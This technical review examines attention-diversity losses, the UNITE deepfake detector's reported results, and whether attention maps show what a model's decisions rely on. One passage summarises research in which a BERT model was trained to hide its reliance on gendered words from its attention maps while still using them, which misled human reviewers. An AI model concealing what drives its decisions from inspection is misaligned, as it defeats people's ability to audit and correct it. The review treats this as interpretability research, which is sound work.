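Precision, the share of flagged clips that are fake, allows a more exact check. If a fraction π of the test clips are fake, R is the recall and Q the precision, the model's errors are its missed fakes plus its false alarms:

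accuracy = 1 − π[(1 − R) + R(1/Q − 1)]

The full model has a recall of 68.75%, a precision of 96.82% and an accuracy of 95.11%, which are consistent only if 15% of the test clips are fake. The model trained with the AD loss but without game footage has a recall of 61.22%, a precision of 96.45% and an accuracy of 72.61%, which require 67% of the clips to be fake. Both models should have been tested on the same clips, so at least one figure must be wrong or must use a different definition. If 67% of the clips were fake, the full model's precision and recall would give an accuracy of about 78%, and the gain from the game footage would be 5 points instead of 22.5.

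The supplement has a third set of figures, for a version trained on DeMamba's training videos instead of game footage. On Celeb-DF, its accuracy, precision and AUC are all 95.66%, and its recall is 100%. A model that labelled every clip fake would get the same accuracy, precision and recall if 95.66% of the test clips were fake. It would also get the same AUC if it gave every clip the same score, because Kundu and colleagues define AUC as the area under the curve of precision against recall, which would then equal the share of fakes. Such a model would also beat the main version's 95.11%. Averaging recall over real and fake clips could explain the main version's figures, but a recall of 100% here would then mean that the model made no errors, which contradicts its accuracy of 95.66%.

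When Kundu and colleagues added game footage to training with the AD loss, accuracy on Celeb-DF rose by 22.5 points, but AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold at which the model answers "fake", rose only from 94.05% to 94.36%. If these figures are right, the model was almost as good at ranking fakes above real clips before the footage was added, and most of the rise in accuracy comes from where the threshold of 0.5 happened to fall among the model's scores. The supplement gives no AUC for training without the AD loss, so the same comparison isn't possible for the loss itself.

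### DeMamba: a possible cue in the length of the clips

The DeMamba test is the best evidence for the AD loss. It contains 10,000 real and 8,588 fake clips, so answering "fake" every time would score only 46%. The fakes come from generators that UNITE had not seen in training, and they show many kinds of scenes, with and without people. On a set of this size, an improvement from 61% to 87% is too large to be due to chance in the sampling of test clips.

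The real and fake test clips differ in length. Chen and colleagues took the real clips from MSR-VTT, whose clips last 10 to 30 seconds. Nearly all the fakes last 1 to 6 seconds, most of them at 8 frames per second. UNITE samples every other frame and puts 64 sampled frames in a segment, so it needs 128 original frames to fill one. A four-second fake at 8 frames per second has 32 frames, so UNITE samples 16 and fills the other 48 places with copies of the last. A ten-second real clip at 25 frames per second has 250 frames and needs no padding for its first segment. Apart from the 56 clips from the generator Sora, some of which last up to a minute, every fake in the test has too few frames to fill a segment, so a model could classify many clips correctly just by checking whether the video freezes.

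The version trained on DeMamba's own training videos, whose fakes are also shorter than most of the real clips, reached 100% precision and 100% recall on all ten sources of fakes in the test. Relying on clip length would produce a perfect score even on generators absent from training, though the model may have learned something better. When Kundu and colleagues padded clips with zeros instead of a repeated frame, the main version's accuracy on DeMamba fell only from 87.12% to 84.68%. But zeros also mark a clip as short, so this comparison doesn't remove the cue. Cutting every real and fake clip to the same number of frames would remove it.

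The length cue can't by itself explain what the AD loss added, since the model trained without the loss received the same padding and scored 61%. The cue could explain the gain only if the loss made the model more sensitive to it, and no experiment has tested that. The AVID clips raise the same problem because they have 16 to 64 frames, so at least half of each segment is repeated frames.

Another result suggests that the model recognises real clips less reliably than 87% accuracy implies. When Kundu and colleagues trained UNITE to choose among real, face-swapped, re-animated and fully synthetic video, it labelled only 63.12% of DeMamba's real clips as real and 59.39% of the synthetic ones as synthetic. Four classes are harder to tell apart than two. Calling a synthetic clip "face-swapped" is a smaller mistake than calling it real, but every error on a real clip is a false alarm.

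### Heatmaps and missing controls

Kundu and colleagues give two visual examples of the AD loss widening attention, a face-swapped clip from Celeb-DF and a clip generated by Sora. In heatmaps from the first transformer block, attention spreads more evenly over the frame with the loss instead of concentrating on the face. The models trained with and without the loss both classify the face-swapped clip correctly. For the Sora clip, the model without the loss predicts "real" with 99.25% confidence, and the model with it predicts "fake" with 100.00% confidence.

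Two examples can illustrate an effect without showing how common it is. Averaging measures such as the entropy of each head's map and the overlap between heads over the whole test set would be more convincing. The heatmaps also come from the block on which the AD loss acts directly, and there are three more blocks between it and the decision.

In neither the paper nor the supplement do Kundu and colleagues measure how much the model relies on part of the frame by altering that part. If the AD loss works as intended, restoring the original background of an edited clip should lower the "fake" score much more than it does for the model trained without the loss. They also don't report repeated training runs from different random starting points. Chance in training could contribute to the smaller effects, such as the 3-point gain on UADFV, which has only 98 videos. It is unlikely to explain the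 26-point gain on DeMamba, which recurs with a second encoder.

Several other results have no comparison without the AD loss, so they measure the detector's performance but give little evidence of the loss's effect. UNITE scored 99.97% on videos from 23 of the 40 forgery techniques in DF40, a recent benchmark, and 95.69% on heavily compressed FaceForensics++ clips. It also labelled 8 of 10 videos correctly in a *New York Times* quiz, up from 5 before the addition of game footage. The quiz is small, and UNITE's figures for it are consistent with correct labels on 5 of the 6 fakes and 3 of the 4 real videos.

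### Comparisons with other detectors

On face-manipulated video, UNITE roughly matches the best earlier results that Kundu and colleagues list. It scored 95.11% on Celeb-DF, compared with 95.10% for the detector PUDD, and 99.62% on DeeperForensics, the same as the detector TALL.

UNITE's reported average recall on DeMamba is 89.60%, against 88.52% for the best competitor in the paper's table. This comparison mixes two measures. UNITE's average includes real videos and is lower than its recall on any single source of fakes. For most of the other detectors, the average is the plain mean over the ten sources, which would be 96.65% for UNITE. The table also leaves out the strongest detector of Chen and colleagues, a fine-tuned version of their own system with a mean recall of 93.8%. UNITE would still score higher, without having trained on DeMamba's videos. But mean recall over fakes does not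 reflect false alarms, so it is a poor basis for ranking detectors.

*Seeing What Matters* (2025), an independent comparison, uses balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real clips and its accuracy on fakes, so a detector that always answers "fake" gets 50%. It reports that several detectors did very well on the DeMamba data and much worse on newer generators. A high score on DeMamba is therefore weak evidence that a detector, UNITE included, will do well on current generators.

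No other group appears to have published a replication of UNITE. The project page does not mention released code or trained weights, which would explain why later comparisons leave it out. *TRACE* (2026) describes a dozen baseline detectors for AI-generated images and video, including DeMamba but not UNITE. *SynthForensics* (2026) tests detectors on fully synthetic videos of people, which would be a good setting for the AD loss because a face is in view and the whole frame is generated. In one of its tests, seven detectors that judge single frames, not including UNITE, had mean AUCs between 59.1% and 82.3%.

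The team's next detector, *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025), learns to tell real videos from fake ones without the AD loss. It also identifies which generator produced a video. SAGA again uses a frozen encoder and a transformer with 12 heads, but its real-or-fake stage uses only cross-entropy loss. A second stage adds a loss that separates the features of different generators. After both stages, SAGA recognised 99.79% of real videos in a test that also included videos generated from text and from images.

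SAGA does not directly test the AD loss, because it has a different architecture and was trained on a large and varied set of generated videos. It applies attention within each frame, averages the frame's tokens into one vector, and then applies attention across frames. A model trained on so much fully synthetic video is less likely to rely on faces, even without the loss. The AD loss may matter most when such data are scarce, as they were for UNITE, which had 161 game clips. Training both detectors with and without the loss on increasing amounts of generated video would show whether this is true.

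## Do such losses help with corrupted images and new domains?

In image classification, losses that diversify attention have lowered error on noisy or blurred images by a point or two, and one method raised average accuracy on unfamiliar image styles by five to six points on a standard benchmark. But such tests rarely show whether a model has stopped using a shortcut, because noise and blur don't remove the link between a spurious cue and the label.

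### Token overfocusing

The attention weights of N tokens form an N-by-N matrix with token i's weights in row i, so a token that many others attend to appears as a vertical line. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found such lines in several vision transformers and named the pattern token overfocusing. Each token's attention concentrates on a few tokens, which are the same for nearly all tokens.

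This can do harm because those tokens are not dependable. Guo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images and compared the attention maps before and after. In their example the favoured tokens changed entirely, and across ImageNet the clean and noisy maps had a low cosine similarity. They suspected that this instability was one reason accuracy fell on corrupted images.

### The Attention Diversification Loss

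Their remedy, the Attention Diversification Loss (ADL), penalises rows for being alike. It first sets small weights to zero:

Â_i = A_i where A_i ≥ τ/N, and 0 elsewhere

It then takes the cosine similarity between each row and the mean row Ā, and averages over the rows:

L_ADL = (1/N) Σ_i (Â_i · Ā) / (‖Â_i‖ ‖Ā‖)

The training loss is cross-entropy plus the average of this quantity over all layers, with a weight of λ = 1. Comparing each row with the mean avoids comparing every pair of rows, which would be slow for large N. The added loss is 1 if all rows are identical, and 1/√N (about 0.07 for 196 tokens) if the rows are equally concentrated and no two share a token.

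The threshold is needed because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Suppose two rows each put 0.1 of their weight on a different token and spread the other 0.9 evenly over the remaining 195. Their peaks don't overlap, but the many small products add up, and the cosine similarity is 0.36. With τ = 2, the threshold is 2/196, or about 0.010. The small weights are about 0.005 each, so they are dropped and the similarity falls to zero.

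ADL compares tokens, whereas the overlap penalties described earlier compare heads. It doesn't require any single token to attend broadly. The easiest way for rows of the attention map to differ is for each token to attend to itself, and Guo and colleagues largely saw this with ADL alone, which produced a strong diagonal in the map. In a transformer that classifies from one extra token, the loss also has little direct effect on the final decision, because that token's row is only one of 197.

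### Results on damaged and unusual images

Guo and colleagues paired the loss with a pooling module, which mixes an average of the neighbouring tokens into each token before attention. They tested the loss and the module separately and together on FAN-B-Hybrid and RVT-B, transformers that other teams had designed for robustness. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ordinary photographs, and its column gives an error score, so lower is better. The other columns give accuracy in percent. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sketches and sculptures.

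| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 52.7 |
| with pooling | 84.3 | 44.9 | 41.0 | 53.9 |
| with ADL | 84.0 | 44.4 | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| with both | 84.3 | 43.7 | 42.3 | 54.6 |
| RVT-B | 82.6 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| with pooling | 83.0 | 45.5 | 30.0 | 49.4 |
| with ADL | 82.6 | 45.2 | 30.8 | 49.8 |
| with both | 83.1 | 44.7 | 32.7 | 50.2 |

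The pooling module accounts for nearly all of the gain on ordinary photographs. ADL hardly changes the result there, but it helps more than pooling on all three harder tests, with both architectures. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the table gives only one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

The size of the gain is less certain, because it depends on τ. On FAN-B-Hybrid, the ImageNet-C error was 45.1 at τ = 1, 44.4 at τ = 2 and 45.5 at τ = 3. Guo and colleagues chose τ = 2 because it worked best, apparently on the same benchmark they reported. They give no result for ADL without a threshold, since the column for τ = 0 is the plain baseline, so only the arithmetic above supports the need for one.

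The benefit varied a lot with the type of corruption. ADL cut the error from 40.12 to 35.61 under Gaussian noise and from 53.25 to 47.78 under pixelation. Pixelation and the three kinds of noise accounted for almost 60% of the total improvement over the 15 corruptions. The error rose slightly for fog, glass blur and brightness. Drawing on different tokens may protect less against fog and brightness changes because they shift neighbouring patches in much the same way, whereas noise disturbs each patch independently.

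ADL also helped with labeling every pixel of a street scene. The score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, rose from 67.3% to 69.4% on artificially damaged scenes and from 60.6% to 63.1% on real footage of night, fog, rain and snow.

### What a corruption test can show

A corruption test measures whether a classifier gives the same answers when its input is damaged, not whether those answers came from the right cue. A network that recognises a fish by the water around it will still do so in a noisy photograph if the water is still detectable. In the two-cue example, damage that halves z₁ lowers the probability of the correct label only from 0.993 to 0.94, and the model still relies almost wholly on z₁. Better resistance to noise could even mean that a network detects its shortcut more reliably.

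ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R come closer to testing for shortcuts. ImageNet-R includes sketches, which lack the colours and textures of photographs, and some photographs in ImageNet-A may fool classifiers because the setting is unusual. But neither benchmark records which cue has changed in which image, so a gain of 1.8 points on ImageNet-A can't be traced to the background or any other particular cue. Xiao and colleagues' tests with swapped backgrounds would be more informative, but Guo and colleagues did not run them.

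ImageNet-C has also become less useful for testing recent models. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that data sets collected from the web already contain blur and compression damage, so most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to models trained on such data. Recent models score so high on benchmarks from that period that it is unclear whether they generalise better or were trained on similar distortions. This doesn't undermine the comparisons by Guo and colleagues, who trained on ImageNet and held the data fixed, but it would make ImageNet-C a poor test of a detector like UNITE, whose encoder was trained on billions of images.

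### A second test of the loss

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) added ADL at four strengths when training small transformers and found no detectable change in robustness. The transformers learned 100 ImageNet classes while copying the attention maps of a pretrained teacher. Ponnock used the ADL formula to measure redundancy, which is how much the rows of a map resemble their mean. At the highest strength, redundancy fell from about 0.468 to 0.444 while the sharpness of individual rows barely changed, so the two parts of overfocusing can vary independently.

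Ponnock compared the robustness of models with and without ADL at equal ordinary accuracy, matching them in two ways. Robustness here means accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, a set of sketches and a new set of photographs. At every strength of ADL, the average change in robustness was between −0.6 and +0.8 points, with no trend.

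This is weaker evidence against ADL than it may seem. There were only three training runs per strength, and the 95% intervals run from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points. Expressed as the same ratio, the gains on FAN-B-Hybrid are roughly 2 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The teacher's maps also had little redundancy already, and copying them kept the students close to that level. Redundancy reached 0.584 in transformers that Ponnock trained from scratch. ADL might have helped these more, but Ponnock did not try it on them.

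Other results in the same work are stronger evidence against redundancy as a cause of poor robustness. Models that started from the teacher's weights ended with more redundant attention than the copying students (0.513), yet were slightly more robust. One student, whose training stopped early, trailed its counterpart in robustness by 5.75 points. When Ponnock let it finish training, the gap shrank to 0.44 points, while the redundancy of its attention maps barely changed.

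### New domains

In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on several kinds of image and test it on a kind it has not seen. A common benchmark, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven categories in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three of these domains and test on the fourth. In *Attention Diversification for Domain Generalization*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2022) observe that networks trained on different domains attend to different parts of the same picture. They infer that each network has learned what stands out in its own domain and missed other useful features.

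Their first loss term works on the last block of a convolutional network. It applies a softmax over positions to each channel, giving each channel a map that sums to 1. It then averages the ten largest values across channels at each position, and the loss is lower when these averages are high across the grid. In a simplified example with four regions, four channels and only the largest value counted in each region, those values add up to 1.0 if every channel puts 0.7 on the face and 0.1 on each other region, but 2.8 if each channel puts its 0.7 on a different region. The term therefore favours channels that each focus on a small area and together cover the frame. The network never uses these maps as weights, so they are attention maps only in a loose sense.

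Meng and colleagues recognise that spreading attention over the whole frame also spreads it over the background. To correct for this, they train a separate network on each source domain and run every training image through all of them. They merge the attention maps of the networks that classify the image correctly, and separately merge those of the networks that get it wrong. They then train the main network to bring its own map closer to the first merged map and further from the second.

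The table gives accuracy on PACS for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Each column is the domain left out of training.

| Training | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.0 | 74.3 | 94.9 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Channels spread over positions | 82.4 | 79.4 | 95.3 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| Correction from other networks added | 82.9 | 80.8 | 95.0 | 83.5 | 85.6 |

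Most of the gain comes from spreading the channels, and more than half of that comes from sketches. Sketches have little background, so the network probably improved on them by making better use of the object itself. With the larger ResNet-50, the average rose from 83.2% to 87.5% with the spreading term and to 88.2% with both terms. On Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects, the same network improved from 66.5% to 69.8% with the spreading term and to 71.4% with both.

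The spreading term also helped networks trained on a single domain, though by less on average. Their accuracy on the other three domains rose from 58.6% to 62.3%. Networks trained on photographs gained the most, rising from 41.6% to 49.2%, and those trained on cartoons gained the least, at 1.2 points. Networks trained on art lost 1.7 points when tested on photographs.

Meng and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the correction, which treats a correct answer as a sign that the network attended to the right region. If a network trained on cartoons recognises a horse by the grass, the correction pulls the main network's attention towards the grass.

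Other methods reach similar scores without spreading attention. RSC, which hides the most influential features during training, averaged 85.1% on PACS with ResNet-18, slightly above the spreading term alone. Small differences on this benchmark mean little. *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition* (2020) warns that published comparisons differ in validation data, augmentation and tuning, and that the results are sensitive to these choices. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), standard training averages 83.8% and the best method 87.3%. The 88.2% from 2022 still looks competitive, but the set-ups may differ too much to rank the results.

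PACS itself has become less demanding. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in the standard benchmarks are not well separated, and that CLIP scores high on them without further training, possibly because it has already seen the images. The benchmarks also lack a planted shortcut, an objection that *Spawrious* (2023) raises about a widely used suite of such data sets, apart from Colored MNIST. The test images look different, but nobody has built in a false link between a cue and the label and then reversed it. The gains on sketches are good evidence that spreading features helps a network handle a new style, but tests with planted cues are needed to show whether it also makes the network stop relying on a shortcut.

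### Patch diversity as a route to accuracy

Work on vision transformers in 2021 and 2022 used diversity terms mainly to raise accuracy on standard test images. In deep transformers, repeated averaging makes the patch representations more and more alike. In *Vision Transformers with Patch Diversification*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured an average cosine similarity above 0.7 between the patch representations in the last layer of a 24-layer model. This model scored 82.1% on ImageNet, no better than a version with half as many layers.

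They added three losses that act on the content of the tokens rather than on attention weights. One penalises similarity between patches in the last layer. Another trains each patch in the last layer to be more similar to its own first-layer version than to the other patches. For the third, they mix patches from two images and train each patch to predict the label of the image it came from.

Together, these losses raised the 24-layer model's accuracy to 83.3%. The last two alone reached the same figure, so directly penalising similarity added no accuracy to them. The mixing loss also gives the network a label for every patch, which is useful whether or not the patches become more diverse. Part of the benefit seems to come from reducing overfitting in general. Without random erasing, a standard form of data augmentation, a 12-layer model fell to 77.5% under ordinary training but still scored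 82.7% with the added losses.

In *The Principle of Diversity*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) went further and diversified the tokens, the attention maps and the network's parameters. A small transformer's accuracy rose from 79.78% to 80.61%. Their attention loss, the same kind of overlap penalty that Lin and colleagues used, added 0.25 points on its own and 0.10 on top of the token losses. Neither group reports results on corrupted or shifted images, so these experiments don't show whether the losses improve robustness. They do suggest that most of the accuracy gain came from making tokens differ in content, and only a little from diversifying attention.

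### When narrower maps generalise better

For synthetic faces, the evidence points the other way. In *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023) controlled the entropy of a detector's class activation map, a 7-by-7 attribution map. An even map has an entropy of log 49, or 3.89. Maps from detectors trained with cross-entropy averaged about 3.65, equivalent to an even spread over 38 of the 49 cells. Maps made from people's annotations averaged 3.0, equivalent to about 20 cells.

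The detectors were trained on 1,821 images and tested on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 synthetic ones from six generators, one of which had also supplied training images. The table gives the mean AUC over ten runs. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Added loss | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.561 |
| Match the regions that people marked | 0.636 |
| Match the average entropy of people's maps | 0.710 |
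| Minimise the logarithm of the entropy | 0.731 |
| Minimise the entropy | 0.758 |
| Match people's regions and minimise the log entropy | 0.775 |

Every loss that narrowed the maps improved detection. The best individual runs had an entropy between 2.0 and 2.5, equivalent to 7 to 12 cells, and runs with much narrower maps tended to do worse. Piland and colleagues conclude that moderate focus is best. The averages support this only in part, because plain minimisation beat the gentler logarithmic version. The best single run also used plain minimisation, though it happened to stop at an entropy of about 2.0.

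The result does not fit well with the idea behind attention-diversity losses. Every pixel in a fully synthetic face is generated, so a broader attention map should capture more evidence. The real faces may explain the result. Those in the training set came from one collection and those in the test set from two others, so a detector that attended to the whole image could have learned the lighting or background of the training collection. Narrowing the map would then remove a shortcut, which is also what widening it is meant to do for a detector that relies on faces.

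The entropy of a map doesn't depend on where its peaks are, which may be why adding people's annotations gave the best average. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) builds location into the loss with a term that restricts attention to patches from the same class of object, so that the network learns whole shapes and gives less weight to the background. This term requires the locations of the objects. For a forged video, the equivalent would be a map of the forged pixels, which covers the entire frame in a fully synthetic clip.

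## Does a spread-out attention map mean the decision uses more regions?

A spread-out attention map does not necessarily mean the decision uses more regions. A model can spread its attention over a whole frame and still base its decision on the face, because an attention weight only sets how much of one token enters one sum. The effect on the decision also depends on what that token contains and on what later layers do with the sum.

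### From an attention weight to a decision

Suppose a detector has one attention head on a speaker's face and another on the wall behind. In the simplest case, the layer combines their outputs, h₁ and h₂, as u₁h₁ + u₂h₂, with learned coefficients u₁ and u₂. A loss that compares only attention weights is minimized once the heads attend to different places, and it doesn't affect u₂. If the wall carries no information about whether the video is fake, as in face-swapped training videos, the cross-entropy loss won't raise u₂ either. The attention map then covers two regions while the decision depends on one. In UNITE, the three blocks after the one shown in the heatmaps could discard information from the wall in the same way.

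A region's contribution also depends on the size of its value. Suppose the face has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 20, and the wall has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1. The face adds 2 to the sum and the wall adds 0.09, so the face supplies 96% of the total with a tenth of the attention. A penalty on attention weights doesn't prevent this, since the network can make up for a smaller weight with a larger value.

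### Background tokens that carry information from elsewhere

A token at a background position may describe much more than the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports an extreme case in large pretrained encoders. In DINOv2, about 2% of patch tokens were vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens appeared mostly in uniform background areas, where a patch resembles its neighbours and adds little information.

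To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained a linear classifier on one randomly chosen token from each image. They also tested how well a linear model could predict a token's position in the image. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Token | ImageNet | Types of aircraft | Models of car | Position in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 65.8 | 17.1 | 10.8 | 41.7 |
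| High-norm patch | 69.0 | 79.1 | 85.2 | 22.8 |
| Class token | 86.0 | 87.3 | 91.5 | not tested |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of their local information and instead held information about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network reuses uninformative patches to store this information. A detector that attends to such a token on a blank wall could therefore be using a summary of the face. Ordinary tokens also did well on ImageNet, although some of them lay on the object.

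Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input removed the high-norm patches and made the attention maps much smoother. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 84.7% for one model, fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for another and rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2. So two models can have very different attention maps and perform almost equally well. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons and obtains a similar effect without retraining.

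*Beyond Semantics* (2026) points out that the class token, which many transformers use for the final decision, attends strongly to these patches. Attention on a plain background is therefore poor evidence that a model is using the background.

It is uncertain how far this applies to forgery detection. The classifiers above recognised objects, not traces of editing, and *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) links high-norm tokens more to structure and texture than to high-level concepts. Darcet and colleagues did not test SigLIP, UNITE's main encoder. They found high-norm tokens in DINOv2, which UNITE's developers tried as an alternative, but only in its three largest versions.

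Information that has moved to other positions can also affect the decision. Wang and Lu put a number on this with the replacement test described earlier. They divide the drop in the class score after replacing the cue's features at one layer by the drop from removing the cue from the image:

W = (z_c(x) − z_c after replacement) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x without q))

If removing the cue lowers the score by 4 and replacing its features at some layer lowers it by 1, W is 0.25, so most of the cue's effect no longer passes through its original location. On two data sets with misleading backgrounds or objects, W fell to a low level and stayed there in 86% to 93% of cases. This happened at a median depth of 57% to 66% of the network, or around the seventh layer of twelve.

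The subtitle's claim that classifiers keep using cues after the cues are removed is broader than this result. Wang and Lu removed the cue from the hidden features at one location, and removing it from the image itself gives W = 1 by definition. But the result limits what we can learn from a late attention map. UNITE's transformer receives tokens that a deep encoder has already mixed, so a weight on a wall token isn't necessarily a weight on the wall's pixels.

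### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language-model researchers had argued about the same problem since 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then average the words' vectors, weighted by attention. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

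Neither held consistently. For film reviews, the average correlation between ranking words by attention and ranking them by gradients was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. For posts about hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1. Both figures rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging. The recurrent network's correlations were probably lower because its vector at each word's position also contains information about neighbouring words.

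They then changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, shuffling the weights at random typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. For many texts, they also found weights that were concentrated on almost entirely different words but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. Attention did matter in one medical task, where a few words in a patient's record strongly indicated diabetes.

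Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the component that computes them and searched for a new set for each text. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will give the same answer. Finding a second explanation also doesn't show that the first one is false.

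Their experiments support parts of both positions. They first trained models with equal attention weights instead of learned ones. This made almost no difference on two news tasks, so those tasks can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the diabetes task, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Next, they trained whole models to copy an ordinary model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention could not differ as much as in the earlier search. On film reviews, one of these models scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model.

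Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter used each model's attention weights in a simple network that looked at words one at a time. On film reviews, the network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the ordinary weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make its attention differ from the ordinary weights. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter. They conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation of a decision, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

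*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) bears most directly on attention-diversity losses, because it used an added loss to train models to keep their attention away from words they needed for the task. In one task, the label depended only on the pronouns in a biography. BERT, a pretrained transformer, put 80.8% of its attention on the pronouns and had 100% accuracy. After training with the added loss, it put less than 0.001% of its attention there and still had 99.9% accuracy. Without access to the pronouns, its accuracy was only 72.8%.

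The models kept using the words in at least two ways. In a recurrent network, information from the pronouns had moved to neighbouring positions, so the network still classified over 99% of the texts correctly when the experimenters set the attention on pronouns to zero. A network that could not pass information between words instead enlarged the pronouns' vectors, as in the example with the face and the wall.

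The altered attention maps also misled people. Three graduate students reviewed predictions from models that relied partly on gender to classify someone as a physician or a surgeon. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention maps, and none when they saw the altered ones.

Pruthi and colleagues set out to hide a cue, which is not the purpose of an attention-diversity loss. But both methods add a term that acts on attention, while the cross-entropy loss rewards correct labels however the model reaches them. A detector could satisfy a diversity term through the same two routes and still rely on the face. Attention maps are therefore weaker evidence after such training than before it, because the training rewarded spread-out maps.

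### Better maps without better generalisation

Attribution maps estimate each region's contribution to the output, so they might seem safer. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tested whether correcting such maps is associated with better performance on new data. They built a shortcut into two sets of chest X-rays. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital's collection. In the second, 90% of the training patients with pneumonia had X-rays taken from one of two views. They reversed both links in the test data.

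They then trained a small convolutional network with masks that marked the relevant part of each image. They trained one version on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. ActDiff penalised differences between the network's features for the full image and for the shuffled one. An adversarial version had the same aim, but used a second network trained to tell the two kinds of features apart. GradMask and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalised gradients outside the mask.

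The table gives the average AUC over ten runs. It also gives the overlap between the mask and the most highlighted part of a gradient map, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | Hospital shortcut: AUC | Hospital shortcut: overlap | View shortcut: AUC | View shortcut: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
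| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Several methods improved the AUC, but they could not be identified from their maps. For the view shortcut, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its overlap fell slightly. ActDiff also had a lower overlap than ordinary training on two other kinds of attribution map, one based on covering parts of the image. GradMask had the best maps, but its AUC was at chance. For the hospital shortcut, the method with the highest AUC made the maps slightly worse, though its results varied a lot between runs.

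Better attention maps did accompany better generalisation in an artificial task where the shortcut was a small marker at a fixed place outside the mask. But a different hospital or camera angle changes the whole image, including the part inside the mask, so a network can attend to the lungs and still pick up the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image.

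Training with masks did not always help either. When the training data contained no shortcut, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the first task and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the second. The experiments used small medical data sets and strong shortcuts, so attention maps may track generalisation more closely in other settings. Still, these methods used masks of the correct region, which a diversity loss does not have, so a broader heatmap is weaker evidence of better generalisation than one that matches an expert's mask.

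### Locating a shortcut by comparing models

Recent methods try to make attribution maps more informative by comparing several models. OSCAR, presented in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), compares three: the model suspected of using a shortcut, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected shortcut attribute. For each model, it ranks image regions by their average importance. It then measures how closely the suspect model's ranking follows the attribute model's, after controlling for the balanced model's ranking.

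One test was to tell blond hair from other colours in photographs of faces. Of 10,000 training images, only 25 showed blond men and 25 showed women with other hair colours. The remaining correlation between the rankings was 0.96, and it fell as the experimenters added more images that broke the link between hair colour and gender.

One study tested its maps by changing the network's features without retraining. It weakened features in regions linked to gender and strengthened those in regions linked to hair. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. Randomly rearranged maps gave 21.1% on average, so the locations mattered. A second network improved less, from 17.2% to 38.0%. On chest X-rays, where signs of the patient's sex are more diffuse, one network gained about 4 points and the other lost about 1.

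OSCAR's tests also distinguish what a network represents from what it relies on. A simple classifier could read gender from the biased network's features with an AUC of 0.982 and from the balanced network's with an AUC of 0.972, although the balanced network was much more accurate on the worst group. Similarly, a background token, such as one on the wall, may contain information about the face that the decision may or may not use.

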